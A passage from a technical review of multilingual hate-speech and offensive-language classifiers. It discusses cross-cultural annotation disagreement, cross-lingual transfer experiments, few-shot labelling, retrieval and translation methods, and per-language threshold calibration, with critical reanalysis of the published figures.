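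The Danish test set contains only 41 offensive comments, so detecting one more or one fewer changes recall by 2.4 percentage points. For a system that catches 70% of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall is about 14 points either way.

The annotators differed as well. Men aged 25 to 40 labelled the Danish comments. Volunteers labelled the Turkish and Greek tweets, with one annotator for most Turkish tweets and three for every Greek tweet. Competitors also had over nine million machine-labelled tweets to train on in English, but only 2,961 comments in Danish. The shared definition made the scores easier to compare, but these other differences still limit the comparison.

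### Same text, different annotators

Researchers have shown the same posts to people in several countries to find out how much labels depend on who assigns them. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) did this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* for CREHate, a set of 1,580 English posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled every post, and each country's label was the one most of its annotators chose.

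The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2% of the posts. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Australian and British annotators judged a Singaporean post complaining that Malays act "holier than thou" to be hateful, but Singaporean annotators did not.

People within a country disagree too, so Lee and colleagues also compared random groups of five annotators drawn from all the countries. These groups agreed on about 81% of the posts. Most of the disagreement between countries is therefore disagreement between individuals, and nationality adds about two percentage points on average and seven for Singapore and South Africa. The extra disagreement is too large to be chance, but culture may not account for all of it, because Singapore's labels differ most from those of the other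 countries and Lee and colleagues recruited the Singaporeans through a different crowdsourcing service.

These differences change a classifier's score. When GPT-4 was asked whether each post in the same set was hateful, its answers matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The gap remained when the researchers kept only posts on which all of a country's annotators agreed (95.3% against 87.1%), so noisier labels in Singapore don't explain it.

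CREHate covers only English. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) had people from five countries label the same 300 memes, with captions translated into each group's language. The share judged hateful was 51% in the United States, 55% in Mexico, 59% in Germany, 60% in India and 63% in China. On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for random groups of annotators. The United States and India agreed least, on 67%. Agreement was especially low for memes about transgender people, where American and Chinese labels matched only 42% of the time.

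One meme joked about New Year in Cologne, where hundreds of people reported sexual offences on 31 December 2015. Only the German annotators considered it hateful. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries' labels differed. About 85% of the reasons they gave were cultural, such as different social norms or a stereotype that doesn't exist in one of the countries, and 5% were translation errors. Judgements about memes may not apply exactly to text, since annotators must also interpret the picture.

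Even a perfectly translated test set wouldn't have the same correct answers in every language. A classifier that applies American standards to Hindi posts will disagree with many Indian annotators, and its lower score reflects a real problem for Indian users. Improving its Hindi comprehension wouldn't fix this, because the cause is the standard it learned.

### Separating the dataset from the language

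When a classifier trained on English does badly on an Arabic dataset, both the language and the dataset have changed. In July 2026, Ren and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by fine-tuning mBERT on OLID and testing it, without further training, on MLMA, a dataset with English, French and Arabic parts. Only the dataset changes for the English part, so they could use it to separate the effect of the dataset from that of the language.

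The model's macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID's test set. On MLMA it was 0.431 in English, 0.366 in French and 0.254 in Arabic. Ren and colleagues call the drop within English the dataset effect and any further drop the language effect:

dataset effect = 0.795 − 0.431 = 0.364

language effect for French = 0.431 − 0.366 = 0.065

language effect for Arabic = 0.431 − 0.254 = 0.177

By this calculation, the dataset accounts for 85% of the total loss in French and 67% in Arabic. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from different annotation standards, because OLID emphasises open profanity and insults while MLMA includes much indirect discrimination.

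The subtraction isolates the effect of language only if MLMA's three parts are alike in every other respect, and they differ in several ways. According to *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum, Lin and colleagues, 2019), the team that built the dataset first searched for roughly equivalent phrases in all three languages. When this gave poor results, the team revised the search terms for each language, adding topics such as illegal immigration in English, "Islamo-gauchisme" (Islamic leftism) in French and Iran in Arabic.

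The resulting tweets differ between languages in how directly they express hostility. Annotators called 89% of the English tweets with a hostile label indirect, but only 31% of those in French and Arabic. Agreement among the annotators was low, at 0.15 for English, 0.24 for French and 0.20 for Arabic, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Ren and colleagues also had to convert MLMA's labels. A tweet could have several, such as "offensive" and "fearful", and they counted it as harmless only if its sole label was "normal". Of the 5,647 English tweets, 1,359 (24%) are labelled "normal", but about half of these also have a hostile label and so count as offensive. This leaves 11.8% of the English tweets as harmless.

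### What it costs to add the other languages

Ren and colleagues then tried to repair the losses with training data from MLMA. They set aside half of each part for testing and drew training examples from the other half. In the few-shot experiment, they continued training the OLID model on up to 500 tweets from one language. They also tried three ways of training on all the available data together:

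- Direct concatenation merges OLID with the MLMA training tweets, which makes the mixture 81% English.
- Language-balanced sampling uses the same tweets but draws French and Arabic ones more often, which lowers the English share to 43%.
- Two-stage replay starts from the finished OLID model and continues on MLMA, with some OLID tweets mixed in (30% of the number of MLMA tweets).

| Training | OLID | MLMA English | MLMA French | MLMA Arabic |
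|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID only | 0.795 | 0.431 | 0.366 | 0.254 |
| 500 tweets from one language | 0.435 to 0.655 | 0.510 | 0.608 | 0.684 |
| Direct concatenation | 0.763 | 0.512 | 0.563 | 0.650 |
| Language-balanced sampling | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.680 |
| Two-stage replay | 0.754 | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

Training on 500 tweets matched joint training in Arabic and came close in French, but the model then did much worse on its original task. Its macro-F1 on OLID fell by 0.36 after training on English tweets from MLMA, by 0.27 after French and by 0.14 after Arabic. The English result varied widely across three runs, with scores of 0.371, 0.686 and 0.248. Joint training lowered the OLID score by only 0.032 to 0.041.

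Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the OLID tweets that remain in the joint training data. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate their effect, because joint training also used thousands more tweets. A run with 500 new tweets plus some from OLID would have tested the explanation directly.

They also attribute the drop of three to four points to the "curse of multilinguality", the loss of capacity when one model covers many languages. Their experiments can't show this either, because joint training added English MLMA tweets along with the French and Arabic ones, and the English tweets follow a different labeling standard from OLID. Some or all of the drop could come from conflicting labels within English.

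A small change in macro-F1 can also hide a large change in behaviour. Two-stage replay lowered the OLID score by only 0.041, but the miss rate rose from 32% to 50%, which makes the new model far worse for people receiving abuse. The drop in score was small because false positives also fell, from about 10% to under 5% (calculated from the published figures). Each joint strategy ran only once, so the differences of about a point between them may be due to chance.

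### Is class balance the main cause?

Ren and colleagues go further, arguing that how well a classifier transfers depends mainly on the class balance of the target data and less on the distance between the languages. Harmless tweets make up 11.8% of the English test set, 20.4% of the French and 27.3% of the Arabic. The gains from joint training follow the same order, at 0.08 to 0.11 in English, 0.20 to 0.27 in French and 0.40 to 0.43 in Arabic.

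Macro-F1 changes with class balance, even when a classifier's error rates stay the same. This makes it unreliable for comparing test sets with different class ratios, according to *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). A classifier that flags every post as offensive gets an F1 of 0 for the harmless class and 2π / (1 + π) for the offensive class, where π is the share of offensive posts. Its macro-F1 is the average of the two, π / (1 + π). On MLMA, this is 0.47 in English, 0.44 in French and 0.42 in Arabic. The OLID model's zero-shot scores were lower than this in all three languages. Because the model failed in each language, the differences between its scores need careful interpretation.

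The published figures allow an estimate of the effect of class balance. On OLID, the model caught 67.9% of offensive tweets, and its macro-F1 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless ones. The table compares the macro-F1 it would have had on MLMA at these error rates with its actual score. The last column gives the recall implied by the actual score if the false-positive rate stayed at 10%.

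| MLMA part | Macro-F1 with OLID's error rates | Actual macro-F1 | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.431 | 41% |
| French | 0.68 | 0.366 | 23% |
| Arabic | 0.72 | 0.254 | 5% |

Judging by the English figure, about half of the dataset effect could come from class balance. The difference in balance alone would lower the score from 0.795 to 0.61, even if the model's error rates on offensive and harmless tweets did not change.

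Class balance does not explain the results for the other two languages, because it should have given Arabic the highest zero-shot score, and Arabic had the lowest. Something else must have lowered Arabic's score, and language is an obvious candidate.

Implied recall differs from the published split. It falls by 27 points from OLID to the English part of MLMA, then by another 18 in French or 36 in Arabic, so moving from English to Arabic lowers recall more than changing the dataset does. The recall figures are rough, but they don't depend much on the assumed false-positive rate. For any false-positive rate between 0 and 30%, recall would be 39% to 47% in English, 20% to 29% in French and 4% to 10% in Arabic.

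The scores after joint training are also weak evidence. They rise from English to French to Arabic, but the table shows that a classifier with identical error rates in all three languages would produce the same order. The gains are largest in Arabic partly because the Arabic score started lowest. Two unrelated rankings of three languages will also match by chance one time in six.

Class balance seems to affect training too. When Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh mBERT on 50 or 200 English tweets from MLMA, it repeatedly ended up labelling every tweet "offensive", the majority label. When they trained the OLID model further on 500 such tweets, its worst run scored 0.248 on OLID, close to the 0.22 it would get by flagging everything there. The OLID score also fell most after training on English, the most imbalanced part of MLMA, and least after training on Arabic. Some of the apparent forgetting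 may therefore be the result of the model learning to flag too much.

The claim that class balance matters more than language is still untested. A fair test would give each language the same share of harmless tweets, as *When Does Hate Transfer?* does, and report recall and the false-positive rate separately. It would also need more than three languages and a newer encoder than mBERT. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that using only three languages and mBERT limits their study, and they leave open whether their results hold for XLM-R.

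## What happens when training data comes from other languages

When a language has few labelled posts, developers can train its classifier on posts from other languages. This works as well as training on the target language for some pairs of languages, but for others the classifier does worse than random guessing.

### Swear words taken literally

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, found that classifiers trained only on languages other than Italian mistake phrases like "porca puttana" for hatred of women. The phrase literally means "pig whore", but Italians use it much as English speakers use "damn it".

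Nozza fine-tuned mBERT on English, Italian and Spanish tweets labelled for hate speech against immigrants or against women. The datasets had consistent definitions and collection methods, so they are easier to compare than most. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Training language | Test language | Against immigrants | Against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 0.777 | 0.808 |
| English | Italian | 0.590 | 0.449 |
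| Spanish | Italian | 0.683 | 0.337 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.630 | 0.839 |
| English | Spanish | 0.633 | 0.546 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.666 | 0.463 |

Classifiers trained on another language detected hate speech against immigrants fairly well. For Spanish, training on English and Italian tweets worked as well as training on Spanish tweets. But for hate speech against women, training on another language lowered the score by 0.29 to 0.47.

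Swear words explain much of this loss. Of the 1,000 Italian test tweets in the set on women, 294 contained "porca puttana" or a similar exclamation. The zero-shot model labelled nine of them correctly, while the model trained on Italian got 291 right. In Spanish, 627 of 799 test tweets contained "puta", a slur for women also used as an exclamation of surprise. Accuracy on these tweets was 58% without Spanish training and 82% with it.

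These words are so common in the test sets partly because the datasets' creators searched for keywords. They would be rarer in ordinary posts, so the loss in F1 would probably be smaller. The Italian-trained model may also have learned to treat "porca puttana" as a sign that a tweet is harmless, even when the rest of the tweet attacks women. A model that did this could still score well, because all 276 test tweets with the phrase were labelled harmless.

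XLM-R also scored lower when its training data came from another language. On Italian tweets about women, its macro-F1 was 0.806 after training on Italian, 0.604 after English and 0.511 after Spanish. On the Spanish tweets, it was 0.859 after training on Spanish, 0.658 after English and 0.404 after Italian.

Adding a small number of tweets in the target language improved scores considerably. When Nozza added 1% of the Italian training set (25 tweets) to the English and Spanish data, mBERT's score in Italian rose from 0.440 to 0.660. A similar addition of Spanish tweets raised its score in Spanish from 0.603 to 0.702.

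Training on another language sometimes works better than training on the target language. On English tweets about immigrants, a model trained on English scored 0.368, while a model trained on Italian scored 0.635. The dataset's creators had used hashtags such as #StopTheInvasion to find tweets, and the English model had learned to react to them. The Italian training data didn't contain these hashtags.

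### Fourteen languages in every combination

*When Does Hate Transfer?* tests many more combinations, mainly on LLaMA-3-8B, an open-weight LLM, and repeats the experiments on two smaller LLMs, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B. It does not fine-tune XLM-R, so its scores may not carry over to classifiers built on that model.

The team fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA on each of the 14 languages and tested every copy on all of them, which gives a 14 by 14 matrix of macro-F1 scores, here on a 100-point scale. About half the posts in most test sets are hateful, so random guessing would score about 50, and a model that gives every post the same label would score about 33.

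For most languages, training on posts in the same language worked best, but in a few cases another language worked equally well. A model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi and 79 on Bengali, the same as models trained on those languages, even though the Urdu posts use Latin letters and the paper's Hindi and Bengali examples use their own scripts. Arabic posts worked as well as Persian posts for Persian (80), and Indonesian posts worked as well as Malay posts for Malay (78).

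Transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction. A model trained on Persian scored 63 on Arabic, compared with 91 for one trained on Arabic. A model trained on Malay scored 63 on Indonesian, compared with 82 for one trained on Indonesian. This is probably partly because the Persian and Malay training sets are much smaller. The worst combinations barely worked, with a model trained on Bengali scoring 42 on German and one trained on Chinese scoring 38 on Arabic.

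The team then tried three ways of combining languages:

- Pooled training merges the training sets of all 14 languages, about 97,000 posts.
- Balanced training uses 1,000 hateful and 1,000 other posts from each language.
- Cluster training merges only languages that transferred well to one another. The clusters are Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian; Urdu, Hindi and Bengali; Indonesian and Malay; Korean and Chinese; and French, Spanish, English and German.

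| Language | Own training posts | Own language only | Pooled | Balanced | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian | 2,060 | 80 | 64 | 67 | 83 |
| Malay | 3,403 | 78 | 62 | 63 | 80 |
| Bengali | 9,007 | 79 | 66 | 69 | 83 |
| Hindi | 4,171 | 85 | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Arabic | 9,005 | 91 | 87 | 89 | 93 |
| Korean | 3,065 | 75 | 71 | 73 | 75 |
| Chinese | 4,950 | 75 | 72 | 76 | 78 |
| Turkish (in no cluster) | 9,010 | 90 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
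| Indonesian | 9,005 | 82 | 84 | 83 | 85 |
| English | 9,000 | 96 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| French | 7,483 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Urdu | 9,000 | 85 | 88 | 87 | 90 |
| German | 9,008 | 90 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Spanish | 9,000 | 90 | 95 | 92 | 96 |

Pooling training data raised the English score from 96 to 98 but lowered Persian from 80 to 64 and Malay from 78 to 62. Seven languages gained an average of 2.9 points, and the other seven lost an average of 9.7. The paper's text gives different averages, including a 5.43-point loss for lower-resource languages under pooling and a 5.62-point gain from clusters. The per-language scores don't support these figures, and they give an average gain from clusters of 2.9 points.

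The text also reports small gains from balanced training for most lower-resource languages, but the table shows large losses for Persian, Malay and Bengali. Unequal amounts of data therefore can't be the whole problem. Bengali had as many training posts as English and still lost 13 points when the languages were pooled. Persian kept nearly all its own posts in the balanced set (2,000 of 2,060) and also lost 13 points, so the loss must have come from the 26,000 posts in other languages.

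The choice of languages seems to matter more than the number of posts. The Persian cluster adds about 27,000 posts in Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian, roughly as many as the balanced set adds from other languages, yet the score for Persian rose to 83. Both Gemma models showed the same general pattern. Pooling lowered scores for Persian, Malay, Bengali and Hindi by 9 to 14 points, and cluster training raised scores for most languages by a few points.

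However, the team chose the clusters using the transfer matrix and then measured the gains on the same languages' test sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from choosing groups that happened to suit those tests. To check that no single language was responsible for the gains, the team removed each language in turn from the training data of the three largest clusters and tested the model on the removed language.

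Models trained on other languages did surprisingly well in one check. A model trained on English, Spanish and French scored 93 on German, compared with 90 for a model trained on German and 69 for one trained on English alone. In the Persian cluster, all four languages scored exactly the same with none of their own training posts as with all of them. However, the baselines reported for this check, 80 for Hindi and 70 for Bengali, don't match the 85 and 79 in the main results. Another team should reproduce the check before anyone relies on it to skip labelling a language.

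### What predicts successful transfer

The team measured how three factors correlated with the transfer score across the 182 pairs of different languages. They used rank correlation, where 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship and 0 means none.

- Linguistic similarity, based on a database of language features, had a correlation of 0.46.
- Temporal overlap had a correlation of 0.35. It is the number of years that both datasets cover, divided by the number that either covers.
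- Dataset size difference had a correlation of −0.19. It is |ln(N_source / N_target)|, where N is the number of hateful training posts.

Linguistic similarity is the best predictor of the three, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. For example, a model trained on Indonesian scored 79 on Persian, even though the two languages belong to different families and their datasets cover different years.

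The factors are also hard to separate. English, French, Spanish and German are similar languages, and their datasets cover the same years and come from the same research group's collection. High scores among them could reflect the languages, the years or shared collection methods. Each correlation was calculated separately, so the results don't show how much linguistic similarity matters once the other factors are held constant.

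The team also read individual posts and found that explicit hate transferred best between languages. A model trained on Persian recognised a French post that told people of a "filthy race" to die, and a model trained on Spanish caught crude insults against Chinese feminists. But the Spanish-trained model missed a post that belittled women through an allusion to a Tang dynasty emperor ruined by his consort's family. A model trained on Korean did better on such posts. The Urdu-trained model often missed Bengali sarcasm that the Bengali-trained model detected.

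The team suggests that shared culture may help classifiers detect implicit hate, but presents this as a hypothesis because it is based on reading examples, not on measurement. The finding on explicit hate fits Nozza's results. A classifier that reacts to crude words can catch overt hate in a new language, but it may also flag people who use the same words to swear at objects.

These results don't contradict Ren and colleagues' claim that class balance affects transfer more than language does, because most of the 14 datasets are balanced by design. They show that transfer can vary widely even when class balance is similar, but they don't show which factor would matter more if both varied.

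### Labelling a few posts in the target language

The simplest remedy is to label some posts in the target language. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested how many are needed. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a version of XLM-R further pretrained on tweets, using 10 to 2,000 labelled tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic or Italian. They repeated each test with ten random samples because results vary a lot when the sample is small.

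Classifiers trained only on 20 tweets in the target language had macro-F1 scores between 0.40 and 0.48. With 200 tweets, scores were between 0.67 and 0.70 in every language except Hindi, which stayed at 0.47. Training first on 20,000 English posts helped a lot when target-language tweets were scarce. With 20 Italian tweets, it raised the score from 0.40 to as much as 0.66. With 2,000 Italian tweets, the English posts no longer helped. The score was 0.78 without them and 0.76 or 0.77 with them.

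The scores roughly follow the formula

F = β₀ + β₁ ln(N),

where N is the number of target-language tweets. For Spanish, after training on one of the English datasets, β₀ is 0.554 and β₁ is 0.036. Each doubling of N therefore adds about 0.025 to macro-F1. The first doubling from 20 tweets takes 20 more labels, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 takes 1,000 more for the same gain. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small batch first and checking how much it helps before labelling more.

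These scores come from test tweets collected the same way as the training tweets. Röttger and colleagues also ran the models on Multilingual HateCheck, which has about 3,000 short test cases per language covering many types of hateful and harmless text. The table shows the macro-F1 of models first trained on English posts that people had written to fool classifiers.

| Language | Similar tweets, N = 20 | Similar tweets, N = 2,000 | HateCheck, N = 20 | HateCheck, N = 2,000 |
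|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Portuguese | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Italian | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Arabic | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

In Hindi and Arabic, training on more labelled tweets raised the score on similar tweets but sharply lowered it on HateCheck. A model that never flags anything would score 0.23 on HateCheck, and the Hindi and Arabic models were moving towards that behaviour. A developer who tested only on similar tweets would think the extra labels had helped.

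Röttger and colleagues blame the narrow range of topics in the training data. The Hindi tweets came from searches for hashtags about Covid and Indian politics, and the Arabic tweets came from searches for terms linked to hatred between Islamic sects. But these two datasets also contain the least hate speech, at 12% in Hindi and 23% in Arabic, compared with 32% to 42% in the others. A model trained on so small a share of hateful tweets could learn to flag too little, whatever the tweets were about.

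*Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* (Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues, 2022) found that balancing the classes in the training data, by dropping some harmless examples or repeating hateful ones, can improve performance. Doing the same with the Hindi and Arabic tweets would help show whether topic or class balance caused the failure.

The failure appears to be reproducible. Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection*, and HateCheck scores for Hindi and Arabic again fell as the number of training tweets grew. On average, their scores were two points lower than the originals on similar tweets and one point higher on HateCheck.

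Goldzycher and colleagues also tested an alternative for developers who lack suitable English hate speech data. They first fine-tuned the model on XNLI, a benchmark for classifying whether one sentence implies another. They then had it classify whether a post implied the sentence "This text is hate speech." This method usually beat training on a few target-language tweets alone, even in Portuguese and Italian, which XNLI doesn't include. Training on English hate speech first still worked better overall.

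They also tried adding questions, such as whether the post targets a protected group. This helped on HateCheck but mostly lowered scores on real tweets, probably because the method's developers had designed the questions by studying errors on the English version of HateCheck.

### Retrieving similar posts from other languages

Developers can also choose individual training examples instead of adding a whole dataset from another language. Sarwar, Zlatkova and colleagues proposed an early classifier of this kind in *A Neighborhood Framework for Resource-Lean Content Flagging*. It compares a new post with its nearest labelled neighbours in another language.

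To select training data, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, used the embedding model BGE-M3 to convert about 266,000 labelled posts from 14 datasets into lists of numbers. For each labelled post in the target language, they retrieved the posts in other languages whose numbers were closest, then fine-tuned XLM-T on the target-language and retrieved posts together.

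The table compares this method with training only on target-language posts and with the English-first method of Röttger and colleagues. Each figure is macro-F1 on a 100-point scale, averaged over 12 training sizes from 10 to 2,000 target-language posts.

| Language | Target-language posts only | With 2,000 retrieved posts | English first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 73.6 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Italian | 66.5 | 71.1 | 70.5 |
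| Spanish | 65.5 | 70.5 | 73.0 |
| Portuguese | 61.7 | 69.6 | 68.4 |
| Arabic | 59.8 | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| German | 60.1 | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| Hindi | 51.0 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| French | 49.7 | 54.1 | 53.9 |

Retrieval beat training on target-language posts alone in all eight languages, by 4 to 8 points. Its advantage over English-first training is much less clear. With 2,000 retrieved posts, it was ahead by about a point or less in five languages and behind in Spanish, Turkish and Hindi. It moved slightly ahead in Hindi with 20,000 retrieved posts, and in Turkish with a rule that avoids near-duplicates, but remained behind in Spanish. The 2,000-post version does need far fewer foreign posts than English-first training, which uses 20,000.

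Scores for French and Hindi stayed low with every method. The French tweets come from MLMA, whose annotators often disagreed, and extra training data can do little to fix inconsistent test labels. Even when trained on 2,000 French tweets and no foreign data, the model scored only 51.8.

Retrieving more posts sometimes made the classifier much worse. With 500 Spanish training tweets, the score fell from 77.8 with 2,000 retrieved posts to 67.7 with 20,000. With 2,000 Spanish training tweets, however, retrieving 20,000 posts did no harm. Each score averages five runs, so a single run that gave every post the same label could explain the drop. The results don't establish a reliable upper limit on how many posts to retrieve.

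Two-thirds of the pool is English, and retrieving only English posts worked almost as well as retrieving from all available languages. In Portuguese, the average score was 69.0 with 2,000 English posts and 69.6 with 2,000 posts from all languages. In Hindi, using only English posts was about a point better. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from having more labelled data on similar subjects, and less from the languages being related.

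A similar post can also have the wrong label. One Spanish tweet, labelled hateful, crudely told someone to shut up, and the system retrieved an English post with nearly the same wording. Ghorbanpour and colleagues call this a good match, but the English post is labelled as not hateful. The two datasets were labelled by different standards, so training on both posts gives the classifier contradictory examples.

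### Translating posts into English

A developer with no labels in the target language can translate each post into English and run an English classifier on the translation. *Translate, then Detect* tests this approach on datasets in 17 languages. For 16 of them, it compares the best combination of translation system and English classifier with the best classifier that runs on the original text and was not trained on data from the same dataset.

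Translation had the higher AUC in 13 of the 16 languages. The gain was large in Ukrainian (from 0.64 to 0.85), Turkish (0.75 to 0.96) and German (0.67 to 0.82), and small in Spanish (0.88 to 0.91). Translation lowered the AUC in Arabic (0.92 to 0.89) and Hindi (0.46 to 0.44), and made no difference in Hebrew (0.44).

The 13 wins overstate the benefit of translation. Four of them are in Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil or Telugu, where both methods had an AUC below 0.5, meaning they ranked toxic posts below harmless ones more often than not. In Malayalam, for example, translation raised the AUC from 0.38 to 0.45, which is still worse than chance. Translation won in nine of the ten languages where at least one method beat chance, with Arabic the exception.

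It is strange for so many classifiers to do worse than chance, and the data for five of the six languages come from the same dataset. Accidentally swapping the "toxic" and "harmless" labels would produce such scores, though the paper offers no evidence that this happened. Until someone finds the cause, the scores can't show whether translation works in those languages.

The researchers also compared translation with classifiers trained on the same dataset as the test posts, in the seven languages that had such classifiers. Translation did better in Amharic, German and Turkish, equally well in French and Italian, and worse in Spanish and Russian. The Russian classifier had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for translation. The Amharic result is doubtful because translation by a small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, reportedly gave an AUC of 0.99, even though Amharic has the least web text of all 17 languages.

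In a further test with fixed classifiers, translation helped more in languages with more web text. If this is right, translation could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. But the trend is uncertain because the 12 languages compared include all six with AUCs below chance. Better translations also brought larger gains. That result is more convincing because the comparison behind it includes only one of those six languages, Hindi.

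LLM translators sometimes refuse to translate abusive posts. Llama 3.1 8B did this most often in Thai. If the system passes the refusal message to the classifier in place of the post, the abuse may go undetected. Further training on translation examples reduced refusals in every language. Annotators checked a sample of posts in five languages that the original model had refused, and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

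## Why one decision threshold treats languages differently

Developers often flag posts in every language at the same score threshold, commonly 0.5. But if both harmless and offensive posts score higher in one language than in another, that threshold will flag too many harmless posts in the first language and miss too many offensive posts in the second.

### Shifted scores and poor ranking

Suppose a classifier scores five harmless and five offensive posts in each of three languages.

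| | Harmless posts | Offensive posts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Language B | 0.08, 0.16, 0.32, 0.55, 0.79 | 0.69, 0.83, 0.86, 0.93, 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Language C | 0.05, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.50, 0.55, 0.85 | 0.56 |

The classifier ranks posts equally well in languages A and B. In each, the offensive post scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs of one offensive and one harmless post. But at a threshold of 0.5, it misses three of the five offensive posts in A, while in B it catches all five but also flags two harmless posts. With a threshold of 0.35 in A and 0.80 in B, it would catch four of the five offensive posts in each language and flag no harmless ones.

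The logit of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals z_offensive − z_harmless in the formula for the score. Every logit in B is about 2.2 higher than its counterpart in A. The classifier orders the posts correctly within each language, but it is miscalibrated because the same score corresponds to different probabilities that a post is offensive in the two languages.

Language C has a ranking failure. The classifier scores some harmless posts higher than some offensive ones, so no threshold can separate the two groups. Catching four of the five offensive posts would require lowering the threshold to 0.35, which would also flag three of the five harmless ones.

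### Score shifts in real classifiers

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested an openly available toxicity classifier, built on XLM-R Large, on cases from the English HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck. The harmless cases are contrast cases, which share words or form with hate, such as a post that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The hateful cases contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table shows the classifier's errors at its default threshold of 0.5.

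| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 61.8% | 18.6% |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 57.7% | 18.6% |
| Spanish | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| German | 51.8% | 40.0% |
| Italian | 46.5% | 38.6% |
| Arabic | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| Polish | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Dutch | 39.1% | 37.1% |

Languages with more false positives tended to have fewer misses (rank correlation −0.73). The typical score of a harmless case ranged from 0.03 in French to 0.83 in Portuguese. Sabadin and colleagues conclude that where a language's scores fall relative to the threshold determines which error its speakers face.

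The typical scores for French and Portuguese make the difference between the languages look larger than it is: their false-positive rates differ by 16 points. The French figure of 0.03 must be a median, because 42% of the French cases scored at least 0.5, which puts the mean above 0.2. Half of the French cases therefore scored 0.03 or less, and at most about 8% scored between 0.03 and 0.5. When scores cluster at the two ends like this, the median jumps from the low end to the high end once more than half of the scores are high.

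The correlation is also weaker evidence of a pure calibration problem than it seems, because this classifier barely ranks hateful cases above harmless ones (AUC 0.52 to 0.64). If the ranking were random, the false-positive rate and the miss rate would add up to 100% at any threshold, so one would always rise as the other fell. Here they add up to 76% to 96%. Separate thresholds could make the errors more even across languages, but they would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

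A lack of labelled data doesn't consistently raise or lower a language's scores. Dutch, Polish and Portuguese are not among the 14 training languages listed in the classifier's published description, yet Portuguese has one of the highest false-positive rates in the table, and Dutch and Polish have the two lowest. Some of the variation may come from the test itself, because the cases in different languages are not translations of one another.

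The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harm in online conversations. Harding co-founded the company, and Kingston advises it. Their paper argues for the kind of approach Tuteliq takes. They did not test a Tuteliq product, and the classifier and test cases are public, so others can check the figures.

Scoring the same text in two languages is a cleaner way to test whether scores shift between them. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) used Perspective to score 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines and their machine translations into English. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more of these tweets in German than in English. For Italian tweets, the difference in scores was close to zero.

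Translation software might have softened the insults, so Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. German Wikipedia summaries also scored higher, even though they are hardly toxic. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all German scores, which suggests a fault specific to Perspective's German model. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't give error rates. Its scores date from 2022 and 2023.

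Perspective's users will soon have to choose thresholds for a replacement. *Detoxify*, the most widely used open alternative according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. The paper calls on developers to validate their classifiers and publish results separately for each language.

Unbalanced training data is one possible cause of a shift. If most of the Thai examples in the training data are harmful, a classifier can learn to treat Thai script itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on a classifier for requests to LLMs, warns of this risk. The classifier's developers therefore included both harmful and harmless training examples in each of 46 languages.

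### Confidence without labelled data

Researchers have studied calibration in XLM-R mostly on tasks other than offensive language. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

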